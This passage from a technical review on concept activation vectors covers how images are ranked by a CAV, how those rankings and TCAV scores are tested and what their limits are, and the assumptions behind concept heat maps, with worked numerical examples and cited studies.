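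Kim and colleagues describe taking the cosine without any mention of centring, as does the *User guide* for CAVlib, a Google code library that sorts images by CAV. Centring also has drawbacks. It requires a reference collection, and the average depends on which collection is used. It also exaggerates small differences, since an image at (5.01, 5) would get a perfect cosine of 1 for exceeding the average by 0.01. Computing the dot product as well takes almost no extra work, and the images whose ranks differ most between the two measures are worth inspecting.

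### Are the top images good evidence?

Looking at the images that best match a CAV is arguably the most common way to interpret it, according to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues. This can expose a bad failure, such as when the top images for "striped" contain no stripes, but a convincing set of top images is weaker evidence that the CAV captures the concept.

Martin, who sorted 500 photographs of grassland by a grassland CAV, warns that sorting is subject to confirmation bias, because someone who hopes the vector represents a concept is easily persuaded by pictures that roughly fit. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues similarly argue that researchers rarely question what a CAV means because it comes with a name, whereas they closely examine directions that an algorithm finds without labels because they have to work out what each one means.

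One remedy is to hide the concept's name from the person judging the results. Cai and colleagues showed a pathologist search results from before and after a shift along each CAV, and asked which concepts the vector captured. For most CAVs, the pathologist named only the intended concept. For "fused glands", the pathologist also named three unintended concepts, two of which tend to occur with fused glands for biological reasons.

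Top images can also mislead an unbiased viewer, because a ranking is most accurate at its extremes. Suppose half of a collection of 10,000 images contains the concept. The scores of images with and without it form two bell curves of equal width, and the average for images with the concept is one standard deviation higher. The best possible cut-off classifies only 69% of the collection correctly. Yet about 97% of the images in the top 0.1% contain the concept, compared with only half of those in the middle of the list, so the top ten will usually include no mistakes.

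Fong and Vedaldi argue that a visualisation should also be informative for examples that don't activate a feature most strongly. They sorted images by how well the predicted area of a concept overlapped its labelled area, left out those with no overlap, and showed one example from each tenth of the list. For "dog" and "airplane", the areas predicted by learned mixtures of channels made sense for most examples, even in the lowest tenth. The areas predicted by the best single channel were interpretable only in the higher tenths, although that channel's strongest examples looked good. Fong and Vedaldi ranked images by overlap instead of the cosine, but the same sampling works for a concept ranking. In the bell-curve example, it would show the mistakes that don't appear in the top ten.

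It would also help with images that the vector wrongly ranks low. *ProbeScout* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls these the blind spots of top-ranked lists. If a "car" vector ranks every car photographed at night low, the top of its list may still contain only cars, and nobody will notice that the night-time ones are missing.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared top-ranked images with other ways of visualising a CAV. When they sorted 100 test photographs of cars, the top images for an ordinary classifier's CAV were street scenes with roads, buildings and vegetation. For a CAV trained on the outlined areas of cars, the top images were mostly shiny car parts, and the cars looked much larger, partly because the cosine adds up the match over every position. The top images gave a useful overview, but two other methods were better at exposing spurious correlations (features that accompany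 a concept without being part of it). These were synthetic images optimised to match the CAV and heat maps of where in a photograph the match occurs. For example, the heat maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners, possibly because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

A street scene contains a car, a road and buildings, so you can't tell from its rank which of them the vector matched. An empty road near the top of the list would have suggested that the vector matched roads rather than cars, but all 100 photographs contained cars. Including photographs without cars would have made the test stronger. The researchers also compared the methods by eye and didn't measure how often people spot a spurious feature with each one.

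A good ranking also doesn't show that the network uses the concept to classify images, because the ranking is calculated without the network's output. Martin's vector for "banded" sorted zebra photographs very well even though its TCAV score for zebras was 0, meaning that moving the activations along the vector didn't raise the zebra score for any photograph tested.

### Scoring a ranking against labels

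If labels show which images contain the concept, an analyst can score the whole list instead of judging a few pictures by eye. Suppose six images come out in this order: concept, other, concept, other, other, concept. There are several standard measures:

- Precision is the share of the images above some cut-off that contain the concept. For the top three it is 2/3.
- Recall is the share of all the concept images that appear above the cut-off. Here it is also 2/3.
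- Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each concept image and averages the results: (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.72.
- The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the share of pairs, each with one concept image and one other image, in which the concept image ranks higher. Here it is 5 out of 9, or 0.56.

Average precision suits a search tool because it gives most weight to the top of the list. For testing the vector, AUC is suitable because it treats every part of the list equally. A random order gives an AUC of about 0.5 and, in a large collection, an average precision roughly equal to the share of images with the concept. The bell curves in the earlier example have an AUC of 0.76, so AUC would show the weakness that isn't visible in the top ten images.

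In *Adversarial TCAV*, Soni, Shah and colleagues (2020) used recall to measure how well CAVs sort images. They adapted three networks to 20 ImageNet categories and learned CAVs for "fins", "tail" and "fur". To test "tail", they measured what share of the photographs of two kinds of cat the sort recovered. On VGG-16, recall averaged 52% over 50 random seeds, but it ranged from 18% to 86%. For "fins", which they tested on two kinds of shark, the average was 18%.

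They raised these averages to 81% and 77% with two changes. Before computing the activations, they altered the training inputs slightly to make the network more confident in its predictions, which moved the two sets of activations apart. They also combined the vectors from several training runs.

These figures don't transfer directly to cosine rankings. Soni and colleagues used random noise instead of photographs as the negative set, and they sorted images by how quickly the class output rises along the CAV. Their labels were also approximate, since a photograph of a cat counted as showing a tail even if the tail was out of view. But the dependence on the random seed fits the instability that others have found in CAVs from linear classifiers, and is a reason to repeat the training before trusting a ranking.

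Without labels, the distribution of scores can hint at whether some images share a concept. *Concept Retrieval* (2025) plots the similarities between a reference vector and a set of images. If they form two humps, it treats the images in the higher hump as sharing a concept. Someone still has to look at the images to identify the concept, since a difference between indoor and outdoor scenes could also produce two humps. A single hump doesn't rule out a shared concept, because two equally large bell curves of the same width merge into one hump unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. At exactly two standard deviations, where there is still only one hump, the best cut-off classifies 84% of images correctly.

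### Searching for images by concept

Cai and colleagues built SMILY, a tool for pathologists that searches past cases for tissue resembling a new biopsy. A general-purpose network converts each image into 128 numbers, and the tool returns the images whose numbers are closest to those of the query. But pathologists often care about only one kind of similarity, so the tool also has sliders for concepts such as fused glands.

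To create the sliders, two pathologists labelled 100 images, and a linear classifier learned a CAV for each concept. CAVs from only 20 labelled images had a cosine of about 0.9 with those from all the labels. Moving a slider adds a multiple of the CAV to the query, and the tool then searches for the images closest to the new point. For a query q, an image x, a slider setting s and a CAV v of length 1, the squared distance is

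‖x − (q + s v)‖² = ‖x − q‖² − 2s v · (x − q) + s²

The first term measures the difference from the original query, and the last is the same for every image. The middle term gives each image a bonus that grows with its dot product with the CAV. At a setting of zero, the tool ranks images by similarity to the biopsy alone, and at an extreme setting it ranks them almost entirely by the concept.

Pathologists tested the sliders with 40 query images covering four concepts and rated how strongly each concept appeared in the results on a scale from 1 to 7. They didn't know which results came from a slider, so their ratings are better evidence than a handful of top images. The average rating was 5.4 with the slider and 2.6 without, and the slider's results contained more of the concept in 99% of cases. A simpler tool, which searched with the average of a few example images the user picked, scored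 4.6, against 2.8 without it, and succeeded in 82% of cases.

Twelve other pathologists then used SMILY and a conventional search tool on difficult prostate images. They rated the examples they found with SMILY as more useful for diagnosis, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.7 for the conventional tool. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, though the study was too small to detect a subtle difference. SMILY combined the sliders with two other ways of refining a search, so the higher rating can't be attributed to the sliders alone. The sliders also produced occasional errors. For example, the "fused glands" slider at its maximum setting sometimes returned benign tissue with small dots that look like heavily fused glands.

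Google has also used CAVs to search for moods. *Enabling Creative Expression with Concept Activation Vectors* (Kim and Lentz, 2022) introduced Mood Board Search, a research tool for artists and photographers. The user collects pictures that convey an idea such as "peaceful", and can give some more weight or add pictures of the opposite. The tool learns a CAV from this mood board and returns the closest matches in a collection. Kim and Lentz say it works best when the pictures share a visible quality, such as colour, texture or composition.

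The tool also segments every image in the collection in 15 different ways, so it can find a matching detail inside a larger picture. This should reduce the cosine's bias against crowded scenes, because a crop can exclude most of what doesn't match. The underlying code is in CAVlib, where the cosine is called a "CAV score". Nord Projects' *CAV Camera* (2022), an experimental Android app, applies the same vectors to photos people take with their phones.

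Kim and Lentz report early users' reactions rather than a retrieval score. Some said the tool helped them see the world through another person's eyes, and mismatches between the user's idea and the model's version often led to inspiring finds. An artist can enjoy a surprising result that would be a nuisance to a pathologist, so only the top of the list may matter for this kind of search.

Later systems also let people define what they are looking for, though not all of them use a CAV. *Morphological Image Similarity Search on the ALMA Science Archive Query Interface* (2025) describes a tool for the archive of ALMA, a radio telescope in Chile. Astronomers select images that interest them, and after each click the tool combines the similarity scores for their selections and reorders the results, without learning a concept vector.

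ProbeScout, from Lv and colleagues, handles searches with several conditions, such as a crossroads with traffic lights at dusk. For each condition, it trains eight small probes, some more complex than a linear classifier, on features from SigLIP, a network that learned to match images with text. It merges the probes' outputs into one score per condition, then multiplies the scores. If one image scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two conditions and another scores 0.5 on both, their averages are equal, but the products are 0.09 and 0.25. The second image ranks higher because it doesn't clearly fail either condition.

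Over 17 search tasks, ProbeScout's average precision on held-out images was 83%, compared with 66% for the best ranking by similarity to the whole query and 80% for the best single type of probe. Another AI model supplied the labels used to train the probes. Without the whole-query similarity score, the probes' average precision rose from 35% with 50 labelled images per task to 76% with 150 and 81% with 300. Fifty is a common size for a CAV's concept set, but these 50 images included negative examples and had to cover every condition in the search.

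## Does a high rank mean that the network uses the concept?

A high rank is evidence that a concept is present in a layer, but the network might not use the concept. A network uses stripes to recognise zebras if changing how its activations represent stripes would change its output for "zebra".

### Sorting by stripes, deciding by grass

Suppose a layer has one channel for stripes and one for grass. Nearly every zebra in the training data stood on grass, so the network computes its output for "zebra" as twice the grass channel and does not use the stripes channel. The CAV for stripes is (1, 0).

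| Photograph | Activation (stripes, grass) | Cosine with the CAV | Zebra output | Zebra output after adding 1 to stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on sand | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Zebra on grass | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 6 | 6 |
| Horse on grass | (0, 5) | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The cosine correctly ranks both zebras above the horse. But adding stripes never changes the zebra output, which is highest for the horse.

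Kim and colleagues measure use with a directional derivative, which is the rate at which a class's output changes as the activation moves along the CAV. The output here is the logit, the number a network computes for each class before it converts these numbers into probabilities. If h(a) is the logit for an image x with activation a, and v is a CAV of length 1, the derivative is

S(x) = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v

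The gradient, ∇h(a), lists how steeply the logit rises with each number in the activation. In the example, the gradient is (0, 2) for every photograph, so the derivative along the vector for stripes is 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0. The derivative along the vector for grass, (0, 1), is 2.

The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

TCAV score = (number of the class's images with S(x) > 0) / (number of the class's images)

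For zebras, this gives 0 for stripes and 1 for grass. The cosine combines the CAV with the activation, and the derivative combines it with the gradient, so the two can disagree completely.

Real networks also encode concepts they don't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) pasted an artificial microscope lens onto photographs of skin lesions and tested a classifier whose training images had none. The classifier's early layers encoded the lens because it was in the test images, but the later layers filtered it out. Their measure divides the variation in a layer's activations among the concepts and the diagnosis, and it attributed less than 1% to the lens in the last two layers. But as the lens appeared more often with melanoma in the test set, the importance that a linear probe assigned to it rose to 12% of the total for all concepts and diagnoses. Scores based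 on CAVs also stayed high.

### What scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 mean

An irrelevant concept is certain to score 0 only if its CAV is perfect. Suppose the training pictures tilt the stripes vector slightly, to (1, 0.05). The derivative is then 0.1 for every zebra, and the score rises to 1. If the vector tilts the other way, to (1, −0.05), every derivative is −0.1 and the score is 0. Over many training runs, the scores average about 0.5.

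In most layers the gradient differs from image to image, so an irrelevant concept can score near 0.5 in a single run. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed the score of "dog" for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that it was clearly high for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other classes, with some spikes for related classes such as primates. Schnoor and colleagues write in *α-TCAV* that scores near 1, 0.5 and 0 indicate a mostly positive, neutral and negative influence, respectively. But the score counts only signs, so it doesn't measure how strong the influence is.

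The score is especially coarse at the end of a network. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that it can only be 0 or 1 if everything after the chosen layer is linear. The logit is then

h(a) = w · a + b

and its gradient is w for every image. The derivative is always w · v, so either all of the class's images have a positive derivative or none do. ResNet-50's last map is such a case, because only average pooling and a linear layer follow it. A concept with w · v = 0.001 gets the same score of 1 there as a concept with w · v = 10, so the value of w · v is more informative than the score. Computing it doesn't require any images of the class.

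Kim and colleagues note that the TCAV score of a concept related to race, for the class "ping-pong ball", became stronger towards the output. The concept may matter more there, but the scores would become more extreme anyway as the rest of the network gets closer to linear. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports this steady rise and gives the same explanation.

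### The banded zebras

In a real network, Martin's "banded" CAV sorted zebra photographs well, although its TCAV score for zebras was 0. The banded texture is striped in a broad sense but looks quite different from the organic stripes in Martin's "striped" set.

A linear last step doesn't explain the score of 0, because Martin used the mixed9 layer, which feeds into another nonlinear block of Inception v3. Martin concluded that "banded" was minimally predictive of zebras and that a CAV can hold meaningful information whatever its score. The second conclusion seems right, but the first is less certain because an irrelevant concept should score around 0.5. You would expect a score of 0 if moving along the vector lowered the zebra output for every photograph, perhaps because the bands resembled some other class.

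The score of 0 may also be partly due to the choice of negative pictures. In a separate test with "striped", Martin kept the same concept pictures and changed only the random photographs in the negative set, and the score for zebras changed greatly.

### Testing whether a score is more than chance

The repeated training that Kim and colleagues use to guard against meaningless CAVs gives one TCAV score per run, typically 500 in all. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5 by more than the variation between runs would explain:

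t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

They halve the usual p-value threshold to allow for multiple tests, and discard concepts that fail. In one layer, for example, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test.

A small effect can pass the test if there are enough runs. Suppose the scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3. After 10 runs t is 0.4, which is far from significant, but after 500 runs it is 3.0, which passes easily. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, so repeating the test can't reveal a problem with those pictures.

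### Checking the score against a known answer

You can check TCAV scores only if you already know what the network uses. Kim and colleagues used their four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The training sets differed in caption noise, the probability that a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption. They again took accuracy on pictures without captions as an approximate ground truth for what each network used.

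For each class, they trained one CAV for the image and another for the caption. They trained the caption CAV on pictures in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the caption. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on images without captions, and in each the image concept had a higher TCAV score than the caption concept. For cucumbers, both accuracy on images without captions and the image concept's TCAV score rose with the caption noise.

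The TCAV scores therefore tracked the ground truth closely, whereas the people who read saliency maps for two of these networks did little better than guessing. But these people never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would interpret them. The ground truth is also imperfect, because a network might rely on the caption whenever there is one and still recognise a cab without it.

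Kim and colleagues also tested a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The score for one type of aneurysm was fairly high at level 1, although doctors associate that sign with more severe disease. The network often misclassified level 1 as level 2, as you would expect if it gave the aneurysms too much weight. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less weight at level 1.

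### Different layers, different answers

A TCAV score describes one layer of a network, and the score for another layer can contradict it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Elements, a synthetic data set of small shapes in various colours and textures. For the class "solid red squares", the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to raise the output for tigers and leopards in one late layer but to have no effect in earlier ones. The CAVs were more than 93% accurate in every layer of the first network and more than 96% accurate in every layer of the second, so the concepts were present throughout.

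To measure how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers gave a score on the same side of the neutral value, which they estimated from CAVs for random pictures. They then rescaled the result:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers above neutral − 0.5)|

It is 1 if all the layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four do, and 0 if they split evenly.

| | Elements | ResNet-50 on ImageNet |
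|---|---|---|
| Average consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Concept–class pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Concept–class pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

An average of 0.868 means that about 93% of layers are on the majority side. Four layers assigned to sides at random would average only 0.375. Still, for roughly one pair in seven on ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers are on the minority side. Testing a single layer wouldn't reveal this, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several.

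Some disagreement is unavoidable, because a vector in one layer generally has no exact equivalent in another. Let f be the function that turns the activation of an earlier layer into that of a later one. Two vectors, v₁ in the earlier layer and v₂ in the later one, have the same effect if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every image

Suppose each layer has one channel and f(a) = max(0, a − 2), so the later channel stays at zero until the earlier one exceeds 2. Adding v₁ = 1 leaves the later channel at 0 for an image with a = 0, but raises it from 1 to 2 for an image with a = 3. The equivalent v₂ would therefore have to be 0 for the first image and 1 for the second.

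Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, an exact match is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with every step of v₁. They think a trained network is unlikely to repeat with exactly the period of a CAV. In ResNet-50, they also searched for the vector in the later layer that best matched a given CAV for "striped", and even that vector did not match exactly. The later layer's ordinary CAV for "striped" matched less well than this optimised vector, but better than CAVs for random pictures.

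TCAV scores can agree without an exact match, because only the sign of the derivative counts. By the chain rule, the derivative at the earlier layer is

S₁(x) = ∇h₂(f(a)) · (J(a) v₁)

where h₂ is the logit as a function of the later activation, and the matrix J(a) contains the slopes of f at a. The earlier CAV therefore acts like the vector J(a) v₁ in the later layer, and this vector changes from image to image. In the one-channel example, J is 0 for the first image and 1 for the second. The scores for the two layers agree if J(a) v₁ and v₂ usually have the same effect on the logit's direction of change, even if they are different vectors.

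Aslam and colleagues found substantial agreement between layers near the output when they used difference-of-means CAVs. They define agreement as 1 minus the average difference between two layers' scores. Their reference is the layer just before the linear last step, and the four layers before it mostly had an agreement above 0.75 with it. They propose using the reference layer's score, which is much quicker to compute, for all of these layers. The reference score is always 0 or 1, so a layer that scored 0.5 for every concept would have an agreement of 0.5. An agreement of 0.75 is halfway between that and a perfect match, so the shortcut is rough.

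### Forcing the layers to agree

He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, combine the CAVs from all layers into one. The method has three stages:

1. For each layer, a small network called an autoencoder learns to compress CAVs into lists of a fixed length and to expand them again.
2. A second network aligns the compressed vectors. It pulls together vectors for the same concept from different layers and pushes them away from vectors for random pictures.
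3. A third network merges the aligned vectors into a single global vector. The expanding half of each autoencoder then converts this vector back into a CAV for its own layer, which gives a TCAV score for that layer.

The scores became much more consistent across layers. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019, while the average score went from 0.463 to 0.373. For "striped", the standard deviation fell from 0.185 to 0.042.

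However, the third stage trains on a loss that directly penalises variation in TCAV scores between layers. Lower variation therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the new scores are more accurate. If a network really does use a concept differently in different layers, the method would hide that difference. A second term in the loss keeps the new CAVs close to the old ones, but it has only a third of the weight.

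The average scores are a better guide to whether the method separates relevant from irrelevant concepts, and the results are mixed. In GoogLeNet, the gap between "striped" and "zigzagged" for zebras widened from 0.14 to 0.20. In a version of ResNet-50, both concepts ended up with the same average, 0.597.

He et al. also report a benefit that the loss doesn't guarantee. In a single case study, they altered the "dotted" pictures so that their activations in one layer resembled those of "striped". The ordinary score for zebras in that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, but the score from the global vector rose only from 0.38 to 0.49.

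### Taking a real step along the vector

Pfau and colleagues changed both the derivative and the significance test, and called the result robust CAVs. A derivative describes an infinitely small step, which can miss an effect that begins only beyond some threshold. For example, if the output is max(0, a − 3) and an image has a = 2, the derivative is 0, although raising a by 2 would increase the output to 1. Robust CAVs therefore use a step of fixed length, usually 10, and record the change in the class's probability p:

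s(x) = p(a + 10 v / ‖v‖) − p(a)

The score for a class is the share of its images for which s(x) is not negative, minus 0.5, so that neutral concepts score 0.

Pfau and colleagues replace the t-test with a permutation test. They shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, train a CAV on the shuffled labels and compute its score, repeating this up to 500 times. The p-value is the share of these meaningless vectors whose scores are at least as far from neutral as the real CAV's score. Unlike the t-test, the permutation test doesn't assume that scores from meaningless vectors follow a bell curve, and Pfau and colleagues found that they don't.

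They tried both methods on concepts that should be irrelevant: colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". The original method found a significant effect every time, while robust CAVs found none after correction for multiple tests. Most of the improvement came from the permutation test. Before that correction, the false positive rates for textures and sharks were:

| | Permutation test | t-test |
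|---|---|---|
| Fixed step | 13% | 93% |
| Derivative | 60% | 100% |

It isn't certain that the network ignores colour when it recognises aprons, so some of these "false" positives could be true positives. But a test that passes every concept can't show which ones are relevant.

Pfau and colleagues had a firmer ground truth for single images. They trained a network on microscope images of lymph nodes after raising the contrast of the cancerous tissue, so that the network would learn to use contrast. They then changed the contrast of each test image by 3% and measured how much the prediction moved. In the layer where the original derivative did worst, robust CAVs correctly identified the more sensitive of two images 92% of the time and the derivative 45%, where guessing would give 50%. In three other layers, robust CAVs were right 83% to 91% of the time and the derivative 68% to 70%. On pictures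 of clothes with artificial textures, the figures were only 64% and 53%.

The step length may not be the main reason for the gain. On the lymph node images, a step of 0.1 still ordered 81% of pairs correctly. The average change in probability also grew in proportion to the step from 0.1 to 10, as it would if the output were linear over that range. Part of the gain could come from measuring the probability instead of the logit.

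Very long steps can also produce activations unlike those of any real photograph. When Martin moved activations far enough along a CAV for "sky", the network classified every image as "ear", ImageNet's label for an ear of corn.

### Replacing the yes-or-no count

The α-TCAV method of Schnoor and colleagues keeps the derivative but changes how the score counts it. In the standard score, an image with a derivative near zero can switch between counting as 0 and counting as 1, even when the CAV is precise. Wenkmann and Garreau found that, as a result, adding random pictures to the negative set makes TCAV scores more stable only up to a point.

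Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α S(x)) over the class's images

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A very large α reproduces the standard score, while an α near zero gives every concept a score close to 0.5.

They derive two useful settings. Both use t, which is each image's derivative divided by its standard error, the typical amount the derivative would change if the analyst trained the CAV on other pictures. The calibrated setting uses Φ(t), the probability that the image's true derivative is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior expectation either way.

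The cautious setting imitates the common practice of splitting the pictures into several batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores. It gives the same score on average, with about a third less variance, and needs only one CAV. To imitate five batches, it uses Φ(t / 2).

Suppose a class has three images:

| Image | t | Standard count | Calibrated | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
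| First | 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| Second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Third | −0.1 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Score for the class | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

If new training pictures move the second image from 0.1 to −0.1, the standard score falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The calibrated score falls only to 0.64, and the cautious score to 0.63.

Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on bird photographs, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 sets of training pictures for each setting. The standard score varied most and the cautious score least, but the order of the concepts barely changed, so smoothing mainly affects how much confidence to place in a score.

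The calibrated score measures how certain the sign of an effect is, not its size. With enough training pictures, the standard error shrinks towards zero, so even a concept with a tiny positive influence on every image will score close to 1. Smoothing also can't correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. In the bird photographs, some CAVs partly represented the species that tend to have an attribute, and such associations can inflate any version of the score. If the concept pictures all show the concept in the same part of the frame, the score can also depend on location.

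## What is assumed when a concept vector is laid over an activation map?

A CAV gives a photograph a single score. To find where a concept such as stripes appears in the photograph, researchers apply the vector separately to each position of an activation map and show the scores as a heat map, called a concept map. ResNet-50's last activation map gives 49 scores.

For bright areas to mean stripes, the activation at a position must match the CAV when, and only when, the concept appears at that place in the image. This is the spatial alignment assumption. If the "when" part fails, the map misses some stripes, and if the "only when" part fails, it highlights places that have none. The assumption combines four premises:

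1. The activation at a position describes the image content there.
2. A channel means the same at every position.
3. A vector learned from whole images is valid at a single position.
4. The vector captures the concept and nothing else.

### Reasons to believe and doubt the premises

The usual argument that each position in an activation map describes the matching part of the image comes from work on classes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, expected each channel to respond to some visual pattern within its receptive field, so its values show where that pattern is. But a receptive field can be much larger than the image patch a position seems to represent. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, point out that, as a result, a highlighted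 region often depends on parts of the image outside it. Concept maps from earlier layers are finer because their receptive fields are smaller, but those layers may not yet represent the concept well.

Some networks predict concepts first and then use them to choose a class. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) shows that such networks can rely on features far from a concept even when the training data offer no shortcut. In vision transformers, every position exchanges information with the others, so it is even harder to assume that the activation at a position reflects the image content there. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports that many positions labelled as part of a concept score about the same as positions outside it.

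A concept map treats each grid position as the location of whatever that position encodes. A layer can encode a concept's location without meeting this assumption. Nicolson and colleagues call a layer spatially dependent if some function of its activations gives the concept's location. That function could combine activations from across the whole grid.

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position, which is a good reason to expect a channel to mean the same thing everywhere. The exception is at the edge of the grid, where the filter's window extends past the image and the padding that fills the gap can reveal where the edge is.

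Applying a concept vector to single positions is less justified than applying it to whole images, because a probe trained on pooled activations has not been fitted to single positions. Suppose the probe learns "living room" from one channel that responds to sofas and another that responds to lamps. Its vector may identify living rooms well, but its map will highlight the sofa and the lamp rather than the room as a whole.

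Training on outlined areas produces different vectors from training on whole images, as Fong and Vedaldi showed with the nearest neighbours of "dog". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that, with one weight per channel, vectors trained on outlined areas detected concepts in whole photographs 73% of the time, compared with 85% for ordinary classifiers.

Vectors learned from whole images can work at single positions. Zhou and colleagues trained image classifiers that average their last activation map before a linear layer. They applied the linear layer's weights at each position and drew a box around the high-scoring area. For 57% of ImageNet photographs, at least one of the network's five guesses had the right class and an accurate box, although the training data contained no boxes. This is a favourable case, because the network learned its activations and these weights together. An analyst,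 by contrast, fits a CAV to activations that already exist, for a concept the network may never have had to recognise.

The last premise is concept alignment. Nicolson and colleagues note that anyone who names a CAV after its example pictures implicitly assumes that the name describes everything the vector encodes. The example pictures usually show surroundings too, and *ConEx* criticises vectors learned from full images for including background features. A direction can also combine things that don't appear together. In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O' Mahony and colleagues (2023) searched for directions without using concept labels, and one they found for police vans also responded to dogs' chests.

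### Which uses need which premises?

A concept map depends on all four premises if its CAV has one weight per channel and was learned from whole images. Other uses of a CAV depend on fewer. In this table, a flattened CAV has a weight for every channel at every position, and a pooled CAV has one weight per channel.

| Use | Local content | Same meaning everywhere | Valid at one position | Concept only |
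|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score or ranking, flattened CAV | no | no | no | yes |
| TCAV score or ranking, pooled CAV | no | yes | no | yes |
| Ranking by the best-matching position, pooled CAV | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Concept map, flattened CAV | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Concept map, pooled CAV | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Concept map, one weight per channel, trained on outlined areas | yes | yes | no | yes |

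A ranking can be good even if the activation at each position doesn't reflect what is there in the photograph, because it only concerns whether the concept appears somewhere in the photograph. If the top-left position responds to stripes in the bottom-right corner, the photograph's high rank is still correct, but a concept map would highlight the wrong corner. A good ranking is therefore weak evidence that the map is right.

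The TCAV score doesn't depend on this assumption either. Kim and colleagues stress that their directional derivative, unlike a saliency map, is a single number for a whole input.

A flattened CAV has separate weights for each position, so it does not need each channel to represent the same thing everywhere. But its example images must show the concept in all the places where it might later appear.

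### Dividing one score among the positions

The formula for a concept map comes from rearranging the probe's output. Let a(i, c) be the activation of channel c at position i, let v(i, c) be the CAV's weight for it, and let n be the number of positions. Adding up the channels at one position at a time splits the dot product v · a into one share per position. The offset b belongs to no position in particular, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues divide it evenly:

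m(i) = b/n + Σ_c v(i, c) a(i, c)

The values of the map then add up to the probe's output:

Σ_i m(i) = v · a + b

Their second reason for including the offset is that, when it is large, leaving it out can give every position the same sign, so the map shows nothing useful. To display the map, they enlarge it to the size of the photograph, blur it slightly and hide the negative values, so the visible part no longer adds up to the output.

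An even split is only a convention. Another option is to centre the activations before multiplying by the weights, but this requires a reference collection.

With a pooled CAV, the weight v(i, c) is the same number, w(c), at every position, so it can move outside the sum over positions:

Σ_i Σ_c w(c) a(i, c) = Σ_c w(c) × (Σ_i a(i, c))

The left side applies one weight per channel at every position and adds up the results, while the right side pools each channel first and then applies the weights. Training a probe on pooled activations is therefore the same as training one on the full grid with each channel's weight kept the same at every position. Averaging instead of adding only divides the sums by n. If the probe was trained on averages, its output is the average of the map w · a(i) + b.

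In 2015, Zhou and colleagues used the same identity for classes to show that a class's score is the sum of its map. They set the offset to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) computes the full difference-of-means CAV and then averages its weights over the grid, to find which channels respond to a concept regardless of where it was in the example pictures. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues prove that pooling the activations first gives the same direction. The proof relies on the vector being a difference of averages. A classifier trained on flattened activations solves a different problem from one trained on pooled activations, so averaging its weights afterwards generally gives another direction.

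### A zebra in the grass

Suppose a layer has four positions and two channels, one for stripes and one for grass. An analyst learns a CAV for "striped" from photographs of zebras, most of them standing in grass, and its channel weights are (1, 1). The offset is zero for now.

| Picture | Activations (stripe, grass) | Concept map | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra in grass | one cell (2, 0), three cells (0, 1) | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5 |
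| Grass alone | four cells (0, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Zebra on sand | one cell (2, 0), three cells (0, 0) | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |

In the first picture, 3 of the 5 points lie on grass. The picture of grass alone scores twice as much as the zebra on sand. The cells of every map add up exactly to the picture's score, every cell describes its own patch of the picture, and each channel means the same in all four cells. The only fault is that the vector captures grass as well as stripes. With weights of (1, 0), the maps of both zebra pictures would be 2, 0, 0, 0, and the map of the grass would be all zeros.

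The maps add up for any vector, even a CAV trained to separate two sets of random photographs, because of how multiplication and addition work. The total doesn't determine the map, since 5, 0, 0, 0 also adds up to 5. The maps accurately show how the probe's output divides among the positions, but they don't establish whether the bright positions contain stripes.

He and colleagues show a real case that looks similar. On photographs of zebras, the maps for an ordinary "striped" CAV also highlighted parts of the sky and the surroundings, while the maps for their combined vector were more concentrated on the animal. They judged a few examples by eye, and the maps alone aren't enough to identify the cause. The vector may have captured the background, or the nearby zebra may have affected the activations at positions in the sky.

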